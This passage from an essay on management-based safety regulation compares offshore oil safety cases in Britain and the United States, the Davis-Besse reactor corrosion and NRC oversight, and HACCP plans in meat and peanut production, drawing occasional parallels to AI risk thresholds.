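The probability matters even more. If the chance of the explosion is 1 in 10,000, the ceiling rises from £93,000 to £930,000, and a measure the company had rejected as too expensive may become compulsory. Nobody can measure such a frequency by watching one plant, so HSE expects operators to test how much the result changes when the inputs change. It does not accept a calculation alone as proof, or let operators use one to justify an intolerable risk. An offshore operator also may not count oil left in the field during safety work as lost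 production, because it can sell that oil later.

### Verification, acceptance and the duty to conform

The operator must list the equipment whose failure could cause a major accident or whose purpose is to prevent one. An independent verifier then examines and tests that equipment, reports faults and recommends repairs. The operator chooses the verifier, who must not check anything he or she has been responsible for. If the verifier has reservations about the list or the checking scheme, the operator must keep a written record of them so an inspector can later see the disagreement.

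The operator of a new production platform notifies the regulator of the design while it can still be changed. The operator must then submit the full safety case at least six months before operation starts. The owner of a mobile drilling rig must submit one at least three months before moving the rig into place. Neither the platform nor the rig can operate until the regulator accepts its safety case. Drilling each well also requires a notification, normally 21 days ahead, and work may not begin if the regulator objects.

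Once its safety case is accepted, the operator must follow any procedures in it that may affect people's health and safety or the environment. Failing to do so is a crime, but someone who departed from a procedure has a defence if they did so because following it would have been bad for safety and there was no time to revise the case. Under such a rule, the habits on Piper Alpha could have led to a prosecution before anybody was hurt, if an inspector had found out about them.

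The operator must thoroughly review the case at least every five years and send the regulator a summary within 28 days. The regulator must accept any material changes before they take effect. It can also order a revision and, if it does not accept the result, suspend the case, and the installation must then stop operating. The 1992 regulations required operators to resubmit the whole case every three years. The 2005 regulations dropped this requirement, which reduced paperwork considerably, but no official now has to accept an old platform's entire case again simply because time has passed.

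### What HSE's assessors got changed

The best early evidence on acceptance comes from HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Operators of existing installations submitted 216 cases by the November 1993 deadline. HSE's assessors recorded their objections in "issue notes". By March 1995 they had sent 13 notes that blocked acceptance until the operator resolved them, and 575 that might block it.

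In a limited sample, about 10 percent of the issue notes led to tangible safety improvements. The rest improved the document, with 45 percent producing a clearer explanation and 45 percent more information. Some of the changes outside the document were substantial. One floating platform had six mooring lines replaced. The owner of a drilling rig could not show that the rig's risks were tolerable, so it withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig in Britain. HSE also suspected that companies had fixed some problems in advance because they knew assessors would look, and issue notes would not record those fixes.

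HSE estimated the change in risk from the figures in 13 safety cases. Expected deaths across those installations fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a cut of about 70 percent, with most of the reduction on three old platforms. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the companies calculated the risks themselves, the lower figure assumed they would finish work they had only planned, and HSE acknowledged that much of it might have happened without the regulations. Of 21 companies in a survey HSE commissioned from Aberdeen University, nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and most of the others credited the Cullen report.

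By the end of 1995, the industry had spent an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on compliance, and managers complained about bureaucracy. Workers were more positive, and 72 percent said that requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident that somebody was controlling the risks. But more than one in five workers believed that HSE wrote the safety cases, which suggests that many operators had not involved their crews much in writing them.

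The evaluation also found that HSE was receiving some design cases too late for its comments to affect the design. Early submissions tend to be vague because the operator has not yet settled the details, and by the time it has, changes tend to be expensive.

### Deepwater Horizon and the American rule

The United States relied on voluntary practice for much longer. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, published a recommended practice on offshore safety management in 1993, and the Minerals Management Service, then the offshore regulator, encouraged companies to adopt it. In 2009 the agency proposed making four parts of the recommended practice compulsory. BP objected in September of that year, arguing that voluntary programmes were already very successful.

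On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP hired from Transocean. Cement at the bottom of the well had failed to seal it. The crew tested the seal by lowering the pressure inside the well and got readings that pointed to a leak, but persuaded themselves that the well had passed. They went on pumping in seawater to replace the heavy drilling fluid that held back the oil and gas. Gas reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 workers. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed meant to shut the well in an emergency, did not seal it, and oil flowed for 87 days.

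Officials had approved much of this work in advance, but approval does little if the operator can then change the plan without telling anybody. The agency had approved a spill response plan that turned out to be badly unrealistic, and on 16 April it approved BP's procedure for temporarily closing the well. BP's engineers changed the procedure again four days later. *Deep Water*, the presidential commission's 2011 report on the disaster, found no evidence that anyone had formally assessed the risks of the late changes.

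Four months before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the crew of another Transocean rig made a similar mistake in British waters. They too trusted a pressure test and missed gas entering the well while they replaced drilling fluid with seawater, but they managed to shut the well in. The commission found that Transocean had not passed the lesson on to the Deepwater Horizon's crew. The earlier rig was working under the British regime, so an accepted safety case did not guarantee that a crew would avoid this error either.

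In October 2010 the government made the whole of API's recommended practice compulsory through the Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS) rule. Operators had until November 2011 to comply. The rule's elements closely resemble those of OSHA's standard for chemical plants. The operator must implement the system as well as write it, and the regulator can impose civil penalties or disqualify a company from operating offshore. But no one has to accept the system before work begins, though officials still approve individual drilling permits and enforce many prescriptive rules on equipment.

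The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the regulator since 2011, expanded the rule in 2013. Everyone on an installation may now stop work that poses an imminent danger, and the operator may not punish them for doing so. The operator must also make clear who has the final say on board, a point of confusion during the Deepwater Horizon emergency. The 2010 rule had let companies use their own qualified staff for audits, but an accredited outside firm must now lead them.

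Audits normally take place every three years. The operator hires the auditor and, within 60 days of the audit, must send BSEE the findings and a plan with dates for correcting the faults. BSEE therefore gets a list of problems the company already knows about, which OSHA did not have before Texas City. The list's value depends on the auditor. The Center for Offshore Safety accredits the audit firms. API set up the Center even though the commission had doubted that API could both lobby for the industry and set reliable safety standards for it.

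### What the audits and reviews found

Black Elk Energy had been under the SEMS rule for a year when, in November 2012, vapour ignited on its West Delta 32 platform in the Gulf and killed three contract workers during welding on pipework. The new stop-work provisions were not yet in force. Nobody had made the pipework and the connected tanks safe for welding, which a permit system is meant to ensure. BSEE's investigation also described workers who feared retaliation if they raised safety concerns. The company later pleaded guilty to criminal charges. In 2017 a federal appeals court held that the government could not prosecute the contractors under the offshore regulations, even though contractors do much of the dangerous work in the Gulf.

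The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, had warned in a 2012 study that audits alone could not show whether a safety system was effective. They recommended that BSEE combine audits with inspections, interviews, performance data and a channel for whistleblowers. They also saw a good deal of value in audits by qualified, independent teams from within the company, because a firm that hands its checking to outsiders may come to treat safety as a matter of passing audits. BSEE instead turned to outside auditors in 2013. Both positions have merit, because insiders know better where to look for problems but have more to fear from finding them.

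The first round of audits, due by November 2013, mostly established whether companies had put the required elements in place. That was a reasonable start, but it gave little evidence of whether those elements worked in practice, such as whether a night shift would find out about a missing valve.

Reviews of the regulator were fairly critical. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2016 that BSEE was still using investigation policies from before Deepwater Horizon. In 2017 it found that weak leadership commitment was holding back reforms, including an attempt to choose inspection targets by risk. A 2023 National Academies study concluded that the industry had become better at managing the risk of major accidents in the Gulf, but that progress was uneven and the data had important gaps.

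### Comparing the results

*Deep Water* reports that between 2004 and 2009, the offshore industry's death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, although the same companies operate in both. Those years precede the SEMS rule, so the figures compare the European regimes with voluntary practice and prescriptive inspection. They also combine Britain with other countries, notably Norway, whose regulator does not accept safety cases as Britain's does.

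Death and injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, as they were at Texas City, and they depend on what officials count. HSE's offshore figures leave out helicopter crashes, such as the one in April 2009 that killed 16 people returning from a North Sea platform. For American operators, reporting hours worked was voluntary until the SEMS rule made it compulsory, so older American injury rates rest on partial data.

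Leaks of oil or gas, known as hydrocarbon releases, are a better sign of the danger that destroyed Piper Alpha. But Britain and the United States have used different thresholds for reporting them, so comparing their totals directly would be misleading. Britain's own numbers are more useful, and they have not fallen steadily. HSE counted 61 major and significant releases in 2008–09 and 85 the year after, while every installation was operating under an accepted safety case.

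Acceptance seems to have the least control over maintenance. Woolfson's *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy* described an inspection that found serious maintenance shortfalls on Piper Bravo, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha. By some accounts, 11 important safety valves did not work properly during a shutdown. In 2003 a gas release killed two men on Shell's Brent Bravo platform, where a temporary patch covered a hole in a pipe. Shell paid a £900,000 fine. HSE then spent three years inspecting nearly 100 installations and reported in 2007 that companies varied widely in how well they maintained safety-critical equipment.

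Britain has had no disaster comparable to Piper Alpha since 1988, but such disasters are rare enough that it might have avoided one under a weaker regime too. The United States has had none comparable to Deepwater Horizon under SEMS, but it also tightened its prescriptive rules on wells and blowout preventers, so its record can't be credited to the audits alone. Individual installations provide better evidence for acceptance. Assessors got mooring lines replaced and kept a doubtful rig out of British waters. An American audit can find the same faults, but usually after the installation has started work.

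### Arguing that a system is safe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Engineers asked to show that a platform is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. She thinks they should look for ways it could be unsafe instead. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms are similar to those in the official Nimrod Review, which called a British military aircraft's safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

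The bias could affect an ALARP calculation without anyone lying. Suppose an engineer has two defensible estimates of how often an explosion might happen, and the lower one makes a £500,000 expense unnecessary. If the employer would rather not spend the money, the engineer could choose the lower estimate.

Regulators are supposed to catch this, but Leveson suspects that reading a long argument for safety draws them into the same way of thinking. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, doubted it. In a 2014 mailing-list exchange, *The Next Accident Awaits*, he asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft did not suffer badly from the same problem. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, from the same list, a practitioner wrote that he knew companies that submitted the same evidence to both kinds of regulator, and he saw no systematic bias in how assessors handled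 safety cases. Both men gave informed impressions, without a controlled comparison.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) defend safety cases more cautiously. They reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as the belief that companies only write a safety case at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Methodologists on both sides therefore seem to share Leveson's worry about confirmation bias, and they disagree over whether it is worse for safety cases than for the alternatives. It can also affect an American hazard analysis, since the team may want to find few problems. The British system at least gives an outsider the job of objecting before work starts.

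That outsider has to be good at the job. Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, argued on this basis in 2011 against the United States adopting safety cases after Deepwater Horizon. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) sums up her objection as the method's reliance on regulatory culture. Britain's approach assumes expert officials who have time to read the safety cases and can negotiate with companies without giving way to them. American offshore regulators were short of money and staff, and they dealt with an industry more used to litigation.

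*Deep Water* nevertheless recommended an approach similar to the North Sea safety case, along with more money for the regulator. Britain's history gives some support to combining the two. Its offshore inspectors were understaffed and ineffective in 1988, and the government replaced the regulator along with the rules. Steinzor's objection is still a strong argument against adopting safety cases without the people to judge them, because an overstretched agency could give a poor plan official approval.

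Both regimes kept their basic designs into 2026. The version of the British regulations dated 6 April 2026 also covers installations that store carbon dioxide under the seabed or produce hydrogen offshore. HSE alone accepts the safety cases for those installations, but it shares the decision on oil and gas with the minister responsible for the environmental side. In the United States, operators still work under SEMS, which requires an audit every three years but no acceptance of the system as a whole. BSEE will have more drilling to oversee, because in 2025 Congress ordered at least 30 lease sales in the Gulf over the following 15 years.

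## Correcting known problems: nuclear operators' own programmes and the Davis-Besse reactor

The company that runs an American nuclear reactor breaks federal rules if it finds a safety fault and does not correct it promptly, even if the fault never causes an accident. To comply, it keeps a corrective action programme, a system for recording problems, finding their causes and tracking the repairs until they are done. The operator has to show its list of open problems to government inspectors, whereas BP could let its auditors' findings at Texas City go overdue without any official knowing.

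The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had such a programme and used it. At three refuelling shutdowns between 1996 and 2000, its staff recorded acid deposits on top of the reactor, and each time the plant restarted without anyone inspecting all of the metal underneath. In March 2002 workers found a hole in that metal.

### The licence and the duty to correct

American reactors operate under two layers of regulation. The first is the licence, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grants after reviewing the applicant's own safety analysis. The analysis describes the plant, the accidents that could happen there and how its equipment would respond. The licence sets limits, such as how much coolant may leak. The operator may later change the plant without asking the NRC if the change passes certain tests, such as not making an accident more than minimally more likely. The Code of Federal Regulations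 (2016) also imposes an adherence duty by making it a condition of the licence that the operator implement the quality assurance programme in its safety analysis.

The second layer covers problems that arise afterwards. Criterion XVI of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix B to Part 50* requires operators to promptly identify and correct "conditions adverse to quality", such as malfunctions and defective equipment. If a condition is significant, the operator must also find its cause, prevent it from happening again and report it to management. The criterion does not define "promptly" or "significant", so the operator judges both first, and an inspector may dispute those judgments later.

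In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches 36 standard conditions to each nuclear site licence. Many of them require the operator to make and implement "adequate arrangements" for some task, such as maintenance or investigating incidents. The operator writes the arrangements, and it commits an offence if they are inadequate or if it fails to carry them out. The regulator can formally approve an arrangement, and the operator then needs permission to change it. The regulator can also require an operator to get its consent before restarting a reactor after a periodic shutdown. American operators don't need consent to restart after routine refuelling, so nobody outside Davis-Besse had to agree that its reactor was clean enough to restart.

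### One condition report

A corrective action programme relies on condition reports, short records that any worker can file. Suppose a worker sees white crust on a valve. Many reactors have boric acid in their cooling water because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the reaction. The crust is boric acid left behind after water leaked from the valve and evaporated. Dry crust does little harm, but hot, wet, concentrated boric acid can corrode carbon steel by more than an inch a year.

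The worker files a report, and the shift manager decides straight away whether the valve can still do its job. If it can't, the licence may require the plant to shut down within hours. The next morning a committee of managers ranks the report. It might give a drip on a stainless steel valve the lowest rank, meaning someone should fix and log it. If the crust has reached the carbon steel bolts that hold the valve together, the committee should rank the report higher and appoint someone to find the cause.

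The investigator finds that the valve has the wrong kind of seal. A careful investigator will then ask why somebody fitted it, and may discover that the storeroom's parts list is wrong and that twelve other valves have the same seal. The plant then has to measure the bolts, replace the seal, correct the list and check the twelve valves, and each job gets an owner and a due date. A reviewer should close the report only when all four jobs are finished. For a significant problem, someone should also check months later whether the leak has returned.

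The report can also be closed with less work. The committee may rank it low because the last five leaks were harmless, the investigator may stop at the first plausible cause, or the reviewer may sign it off too early. A plant typically produces thousands of reports a year and cannot investigate them all in depth, so the ranking largely determines which ones it does.

### Who checks the programme

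Inspectors check the programme by sampling it. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper from the NRC's senior staff to its commissioners, lists four methods. Inspectors, some of them stationed permanently at the plant, routinely review how the operator runs the programme. They look for trends twice a year and follow up selected problems in depth each year. A team has also visited every two years to examine the programme as a whole. Under the sample sizes in Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, inspectors will now follow up seven to nine problems a year at each site, so they have to choose carefully which ones to examine.

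The NRC grades findings by colour. Green means very low safety significance, and white, yellow and red are progressively worse and bring more inspection.

The industry also runs its own checks. Nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. INPO circulates lessons from equipment failures and, about every two years, sends a team that includes staff from other plants to evaluate each plant. Its ratings affect insurance premiums, so executives have a reason to care about them. INPO keeps the evaluations from the public, partly so that people will speak frankly, but the NRC can read them under an agreement with INPO. INPO's teams did not find the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

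### Six years of deposits

A subsidiary of FirstEnergy ran Davis-Besse, which is on the shore of Lake Erie. The lid of its reactor vessel, called the head, was a dome of carbon steel 6.63 inches thick with a thin stainless steel lining. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, passed through it, most of them for control rods. The water inside the vessel was at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If a nozzle cracked, some of this water could seep onto the dome and boil away, leaving behind the acid it contained.

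According to the NRC's brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the NRC and the industry had considered severe corrosion of the head in 1993 and thought it unlikely because plants would detect a leaking nozzle first. That assumption was reasonable only if people could see the nozzles and looked at them.

Davis-Besse also had a programme for boric acid. In 1988 the NRC asked operators of this type of reactor to find small leaks, clean up the deposits and check the metal for damage. In 1998 staff at Davis-Besse found that acid had destroyed some of the nuts holding a valve together, which gave the company a recent reason to take this seriously. The NRC cited the company for a violation, and the company promised improvements.

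The head was harder to inspect than a valve. Staff had to look through small openings at the base of the surrounding structure and could not properly see or reach the top of the dome. In the early 1990s engineers had proposed cutting larger openings, but managers repeatedly postponed the work. In 1996 and 1998 staff found deposits on the head and left some of them in place. They blamed leaking flanges higher up, which was plausible because flanges on this type of reactor had a history of leaking.

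By 2000 the deposits had turned rust-red and flowed out through the openings. Workers washed the head with hot water but did not remove all the deposits. The condition report nevertheless recorded that they had removed the deposits and found no damage to the head, and the plant closed the report.

Signs also appeared elsewhere in the building. Boric acid coated the air coolers, which workers had to clean repeatedly. From 1999 it also clogged the filters on radiation monitors, and staff eventually had to change them every other day instead of about once a month. A laboratory found fine particles of rust in the filters. The plant was also losing a small amount of coolant that staff could not account for, but the leak was well below the licence limit of one gallon a minute. Each sign was recorded separately and had a tolerable explanation, and nobody considered them together.

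### The bulletin and the February date

In early 2001 the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina, which has reactors of a similar design, found cracks running around some of the nozzles. A crack like this can sever a nozzle, and the pressure would then shoot it out of the head. On 3 August the NRC asked operators in Bulletin 2001-01 how they had inspected their nozzles and what they planned to do next. Operators of high-risk plants who did not intend to inspect by the end of the year had to justify the delay.

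FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down by 31 December 2001 but never issued it. NIRS's *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a critical account from an anti-nuclear group, describes how the staff agreed with the company on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002. The staff wrote that they had enough information to justify running the plant until then.

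The company had supplied much of that information. In letters and meetings that autumn, it cited its earlier inspections of the head as evidence that the nozzles were sound, but it did not properly disclose that deposits had hidden many of the nozzles.

The reactor shut down on 16 February, and inspectors found cracked nozzles. In early March, one of them tilted while workers were repairing it, which should have been impossible in solid steel. The workers cleared the deposits around it and found, by chance, a cavity with a surface area of 20 to 30 square inches. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* records that the cavity went through the full 6.63 inches of carbon steel. Only the stainless steel lining, which was less than half an inch thick and not designed for the purpose, was holding back the water.

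If the lining had burst, coolant would have escaped through the top of the reactor. Emergency pumps are meant to replace lost coolant, but engineers later realised that debris from such a leak could have blocked the pumps' water supply.

The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $600 million in repairs and replacement power. In 2005 the NRC fined it $5.45 million, the largest penalty the agency had ever proposed. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution, including $4.3 million for community projects. It accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC. Juries later convicted two of its former engineers. The penalties came to only about 6 percent of the shutdown's cost, so the risk of losing the reactor should have been a much stronger incentive than the risk of fines to look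 under the deposits, but neither was enough.

### Operator, regulator or both

FirstEnergy's own investigation concluded that managers had put production ahead of safety and had done the minimum to satisfy the rules. No official review disputed that the operator was at fault, but the reviews differed over how far the NRC shared the blame, and for what.

An NRC task force reported in September 2002 that the damage had been preventable. It found that the operator had given safety problems too little attention. It also found that the NRC and the industry had failed to learn from earlier leaks and cracks, and that the NRC had not put together information it already had. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page reports 51 recommendations, of which senior managers endorsed 49.

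The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, concluded in December 2002 that the February date stemmed in large part from a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. In his view, the staff had in effect demanded proof that the reactor was unsafe, when they should have required the company to provide reasonable assurance that it was safe. The NRC's chairman rejected this and said the decision had rested on safety. In testimony to the Senate, Lochbaum (2004), a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, cited a second report by the Inspector General on the NRC's oversight of the April 2000 shutdown.

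GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) concluded that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion. NRC inspectors knew of signs of leakage and corrosion but did not recognise their importance or pass on all they knew. One had seen a photograph of the rust-coloured deposits during the 2000 shutdown. The NRC also regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. GAO judged that the risk estimate behind the February decision was too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the risk the NRC normally accepted. The NRC (2004) objected that GAO's draft lacked a balanced perspective.

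The missed photograph seems to have mattered more than the February compromise. The compromise gave the cavity about seven more weeks to grow, whereas an inspector who had insisted on a clean head in April 2000 would have exposed the problem nearly two years earlier. The NRC deserves credit for the bulletin, which led the company to examine the nozzles closely, though it was issued about a different danger.

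Criterion XVI already required FirstEnergy to make the correction it failed to make. The NRC could punish the company afterwards, but the requirement did little good while the company was recording the wrong cause and the inspectors were accepting its records.

### Inspection after Davis-Besse

In 2003 the NRC ordered operators to inspect their reactor heads using specified methods at specified intervals, and it later wrote similar requirements into its regulations. In effect, it replaced part of a self-written programme with a prescriptive rule. This probably helped at Davis-Besse itself, where a 2010 inspection found cracks in about a third of the nozzles on the replacement head before they had caused serious corrosion. The NRC also began to consider safety culture in its inspections, including whether workers feel free to raise concerns.

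The NRC is now cutting inspection. Congress told it in 2024 to make oversight more efficient, and the president ordered it in May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens. In July 2025 inspectors began taking the minimum number of samples instead of the usual average. In February 2026 King proposed further cuts that would reduce routine inspection at a typical site by 38 percent in total, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records that the commissioners approved most of the plan on 25 March but changed two inspections that directly concern known or hidden faults.

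| | Before | Staff proposal | Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective action team | Four people every two years | No routine visit | Two people every three years, looking only at the corrective action programme |
| Engineering inspection | About 280 hours a year | 175 hours a year | 175 hours every three years, or about 58 a year |

The staff had a reasonable case for dropping the team visit. Over ten years, inspectors had made 972 findings under the procedure for checking corrective action, more than under any other. Twelve were rated white, and none of the twelve came from team visits. Inspectors doing daily work and following up individual problems were more likely to find something serious. A team might still notice a general weakness that no single finding would show, which may be why the commissioners kept the visit in a smaller form.

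King also recommended spending fewer hours reviewing boric acid corrosion, citing inspectors' views and the industry's performance. The threshold for recording a green finding will also rise, so that an inspector will generally write up a fault only if it has had an actual effect. Faults that might cause trouble later will count as minor. The operator must still correct them, but they will not appear as findings in public inspection reports. Under this test, an inspector who saw rusty deposits on a working reactor head might well have to call them minor. The official who signed for the NRC's Midwestern region, which oversees Davis-Besse, did not concur with the paper. King says a formal dissent concerned the new threshold, but the NRC has not published the dissent.

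The evidence for the cuts is that reactors have become safer. Between 2000 and 2024, events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60 percent and emergency shutdowns by about half. Inspection hours had fallen by only 7 percent before the recent changes. This is much better evidence than the reputation of a single plant. But the reactors became safer under the heavier inspection, and King concedes that the NRC may miss some hidden faults and be slower to notice early signs of decline.

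So far the NRC has mostly reduced its own checking without giving formal weight to operators' self-assessments. Inspectors may choose those assessments as one of their annual samples but do not have to. In practice, fewer inspections leave more of the checking to operators. The shift goes further in security, where the NRC will stop leading mock attacks on plants by 2028 and will instead observe while operators run the drills, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

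A broader rule that the NRC proposed in July 2026 would let operators use their own risk calculations to show that a plant change needs no prior approval. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency hoped to send the commissioners a final version around the end of the year. The proposal also includes a simpler alternative to Appendix B, but only for new plants that copy an earlier one, so existing reactors would remain under Criterion XVI. The NRC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, supported the rule in general but warned in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) that removing prescriptive requirements could accidentally create new vulnerabilities.

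The NRC will have fewer experienced people to notice them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior staff and would replace them with "interns and fellows", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts.

The commissioners have said that the staff may increase inspection again if safety performance declines significantly. The staff plan to assess the changes by December 2028 and will then consider whether the NRC's agreement with INPO needs updating.

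## Measurable limits: hazard control plans in food production

Food plants write their safety plans under a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), which requires the firm to attach a limit, usually a number, to each of its most important precautions. For example, a meat plant's plan may promise to cook every hamburger to 160°F (71°C), which anyone can check with a thermometer. That leaves the plant less room to argue than a nuclear operator has over whether it corrected a fault "promptly".

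HACCP began around 1960, when Pillsbury, working with NASA and the US Army's food laboratories, had to supply astronauts with meals that were almost certain not to make them ill in orbit. Laboratory testing destroys the food tested, so Pillsbury would have had to use up most of each batch to be confident about the rest. It decided to control the production process instead, and presented the method to the wider industry in 1971.

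The method now has seven principles. Here they are for an invented plant that sells cooked hamburgers:

| Principle | What the plant writes |
|---|---|
| Analyse the hazards | Raw beef may carry *E. coli* O157:H7 or Salmonella |
| Find the critical control points | The oven, the last step that can kill them |
| Set critical limits | The centre of every patty reaches 160°F |
| Monitor | A worker probes patties as they leave the oven every 30 minutes |
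| Plan corrective actions | Hold everything cooked since the last good reading |
| Verify | A supervisor tests the thermometer daily and reviews the log |
| Keep records | Readings, times, initials, and what happened after any failure |

Suppose a worker logs 164°F at 9:00, 163°F at 9:30 and 156°F at 10:00. The last reading is a deviation, so the worker stops the line. The oven cooks 6,000 patties an hour, so the plant must hold the 3,000 it has made since 9:30, any of which may be undercooked. A mechanic finds that the conveyor is running too fast, slows it and locks the control. The plant then cooks the held patties again or destroys them, and someone checks the paperwork before anything ships. If the plant had checked only every two hours, it might have had to hold 12,000 patties, so it has a commercial reason to check often.

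### The 1996 meat rule and the Salmonella test

In 1993 undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain infected more than 700 people in the western United States with *E. coli* O157:H7, and four children died. Washington State had recently raised its minimum cooking temperature to 155°F, but the chain still used the federal figure of 140°F. Frontline's *Supreme Beef v. USDA* traces the government's reform of meat inspection to this outbreak. Until then inspectors had mostly checked carcasses by sight, touch and smell, which does not reveal bacteria.

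The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) issued its HACCP rule in 1996. The rule requires every meat and poultry plant to write a plan and follow it. The department's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) does not approve plans in advance, but it can act against a plant whose workers skip tasks in the plan.

The plant picks its own critical limits but needs evidence that they work. The evidence for cooking is excellent because microbiologists have measured for decades how quickly heat kills bacteria. AI developers have no agreed measurement of similar quality. A plant that grinds raw beef has no step that kills bacteria, and a log of refrigerator temperatures gives much weaker assurance that the meat is safe. USDA therefore added a performance standard for raw meat. This is consistent with a wider pattern. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that government agencies commonly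 define how much risk is acceptable in food, nuclear energy, pharmaceuticals and aviation.

For ground beef, FSIS set the pass mark at the national average, 7.5 percent of samples positive for Salmonella. It tested each plant in sets of 53 samples and allowed five positives per set. A plant running at exactly 7.5 percent had about an 80 percent chance of passing a set, so one failure could be bad luck, but its chance of failing three in a row was under 1 percent. After a third failure FSIS would withdraw its inspectors, which closes a plant because nobody may sell uninspected meat.

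Supreme Beef, a Texas grinder, failed its first set of tests with 47 percent of samples positive and its second with 20.8 percent. The company said that only 7.5 percent of its own parallel samples in the second round were positive. FSIS granted it a delay after it committed to installing a very hot water system on its processing lines, but withdrew the delay on learning that the company was only considering this. When a third failure looked certain, FSIS moved to suspend inspection, and Supreme Beef sued.

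The company said the beef trimmings it bought were already contaminated when they arrived. Higginbotham (2001), writing for a three-judge appeals panel in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture*, ruled for the company. The statute covers meat that insanitary conditions in a plant may have "rendered" harmful, and he read that word as requiring a change inside the plant. FSIS tested only the finished meat, so it could not tell whether the contamination came from the plant or its supplier. Better measurement would not have made the standard valid, because the court also held that spreading Salmonella from one piece of beef to another did not make meat harmful in the legal sense, since ordinary cooking kills it.

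This is a defensible reading of the statute but an awkward safety policy, because choosing a clean supplier is one of the few effective controls a grinder has.

The ruling took away USDA's power to close a plant for exceeding the limit, as CIDRAP News' *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001) reported. USDA kept testing, and said that failing two sets of tests would bring an immediate review of the plant's safety system, according to Food Engineering. Exceeding the limit became a reason to review the plan, and officials then had to find something wrong with the plan or the plant. More recently, USDA spent years developing Salmonella standards for raw poultry but shelved them in 2025, according to Truthdig's *After USDA Cuts, Complaints Over Food Safety Spike*.

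### Whether food became safer

USDA found that Salmonella in meat was roughly 10 to 60 percent lower after the rule than before, depending on the product. The combined incidence of seven bacterial infections that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. *Management-Based Regulation* reports both figures and treats them as suggestive, which seems right.

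Both are before-and-after comparisons without a control group. USDA phased the rule in by plant size between 1998 and 2000, but large and small plants make different products, so comparing them would not isolate the rule's effect. The CDC's count also includes illness from eggs, vegetables and other foods the rule didn't cover. Restaurants also had reasons apart from the rule to cook hamburgers longer after 1993.

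The plans were often poor. In 2000 and 2001, USDA reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant HACCP violations in 44, mostly because the hazard analysis was incomplete. The 47 were under 1 percent of all plants and may not have been typical. But if incomplete plans were common while Salmonella was falling, then either an incomplete plan still provides much of the benefit or something else caused part of the decline.

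By 2010 the CDC found *E. coli* O157 infections 44 percent below their level in the late 1990s, while Salmonella infections had not fallen significantly, even though plants were writing HACCP plans for both. One difference is that in 1994 USDA had made any *E. coli* O157 in raw ground beef illegal, so a positive test had legal force that a positive Salmonella test lacked. The two bacteria also spread differently, and Salmonella reaches people through many more foods, so this is weak evidence that hard limits help, though I would not ignore it.

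### Peanut Corporation of America and the 2011 law

Peanut Corporation of America made peanut butter and paste for other food companies. In 2008 and 2009 Salmonella from its products infected more than 700 people, and nine died. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most food other than meat, did not then require a HACCP plan for peanuts. The company's customers relied on audits and on certificates of laboratory results.

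An auditor paid by the company had rated its plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior" in 2008. FDA investigators later found that the plant had detected Salmonella 12 times in two years and had sometimes shipped the batch after a second test came back negative. Salmonella is patchy in peanut butter, so a negative retest proves little. If one test has a 30 percent chance of finding the contamination, a retest will miss it 70 percent of the time. The company also sent customers certificates for batches it had not tested. The plant had not established that its roaster reliably killed Salmonella, so it lacked evidence for what should have been its main critical limit.

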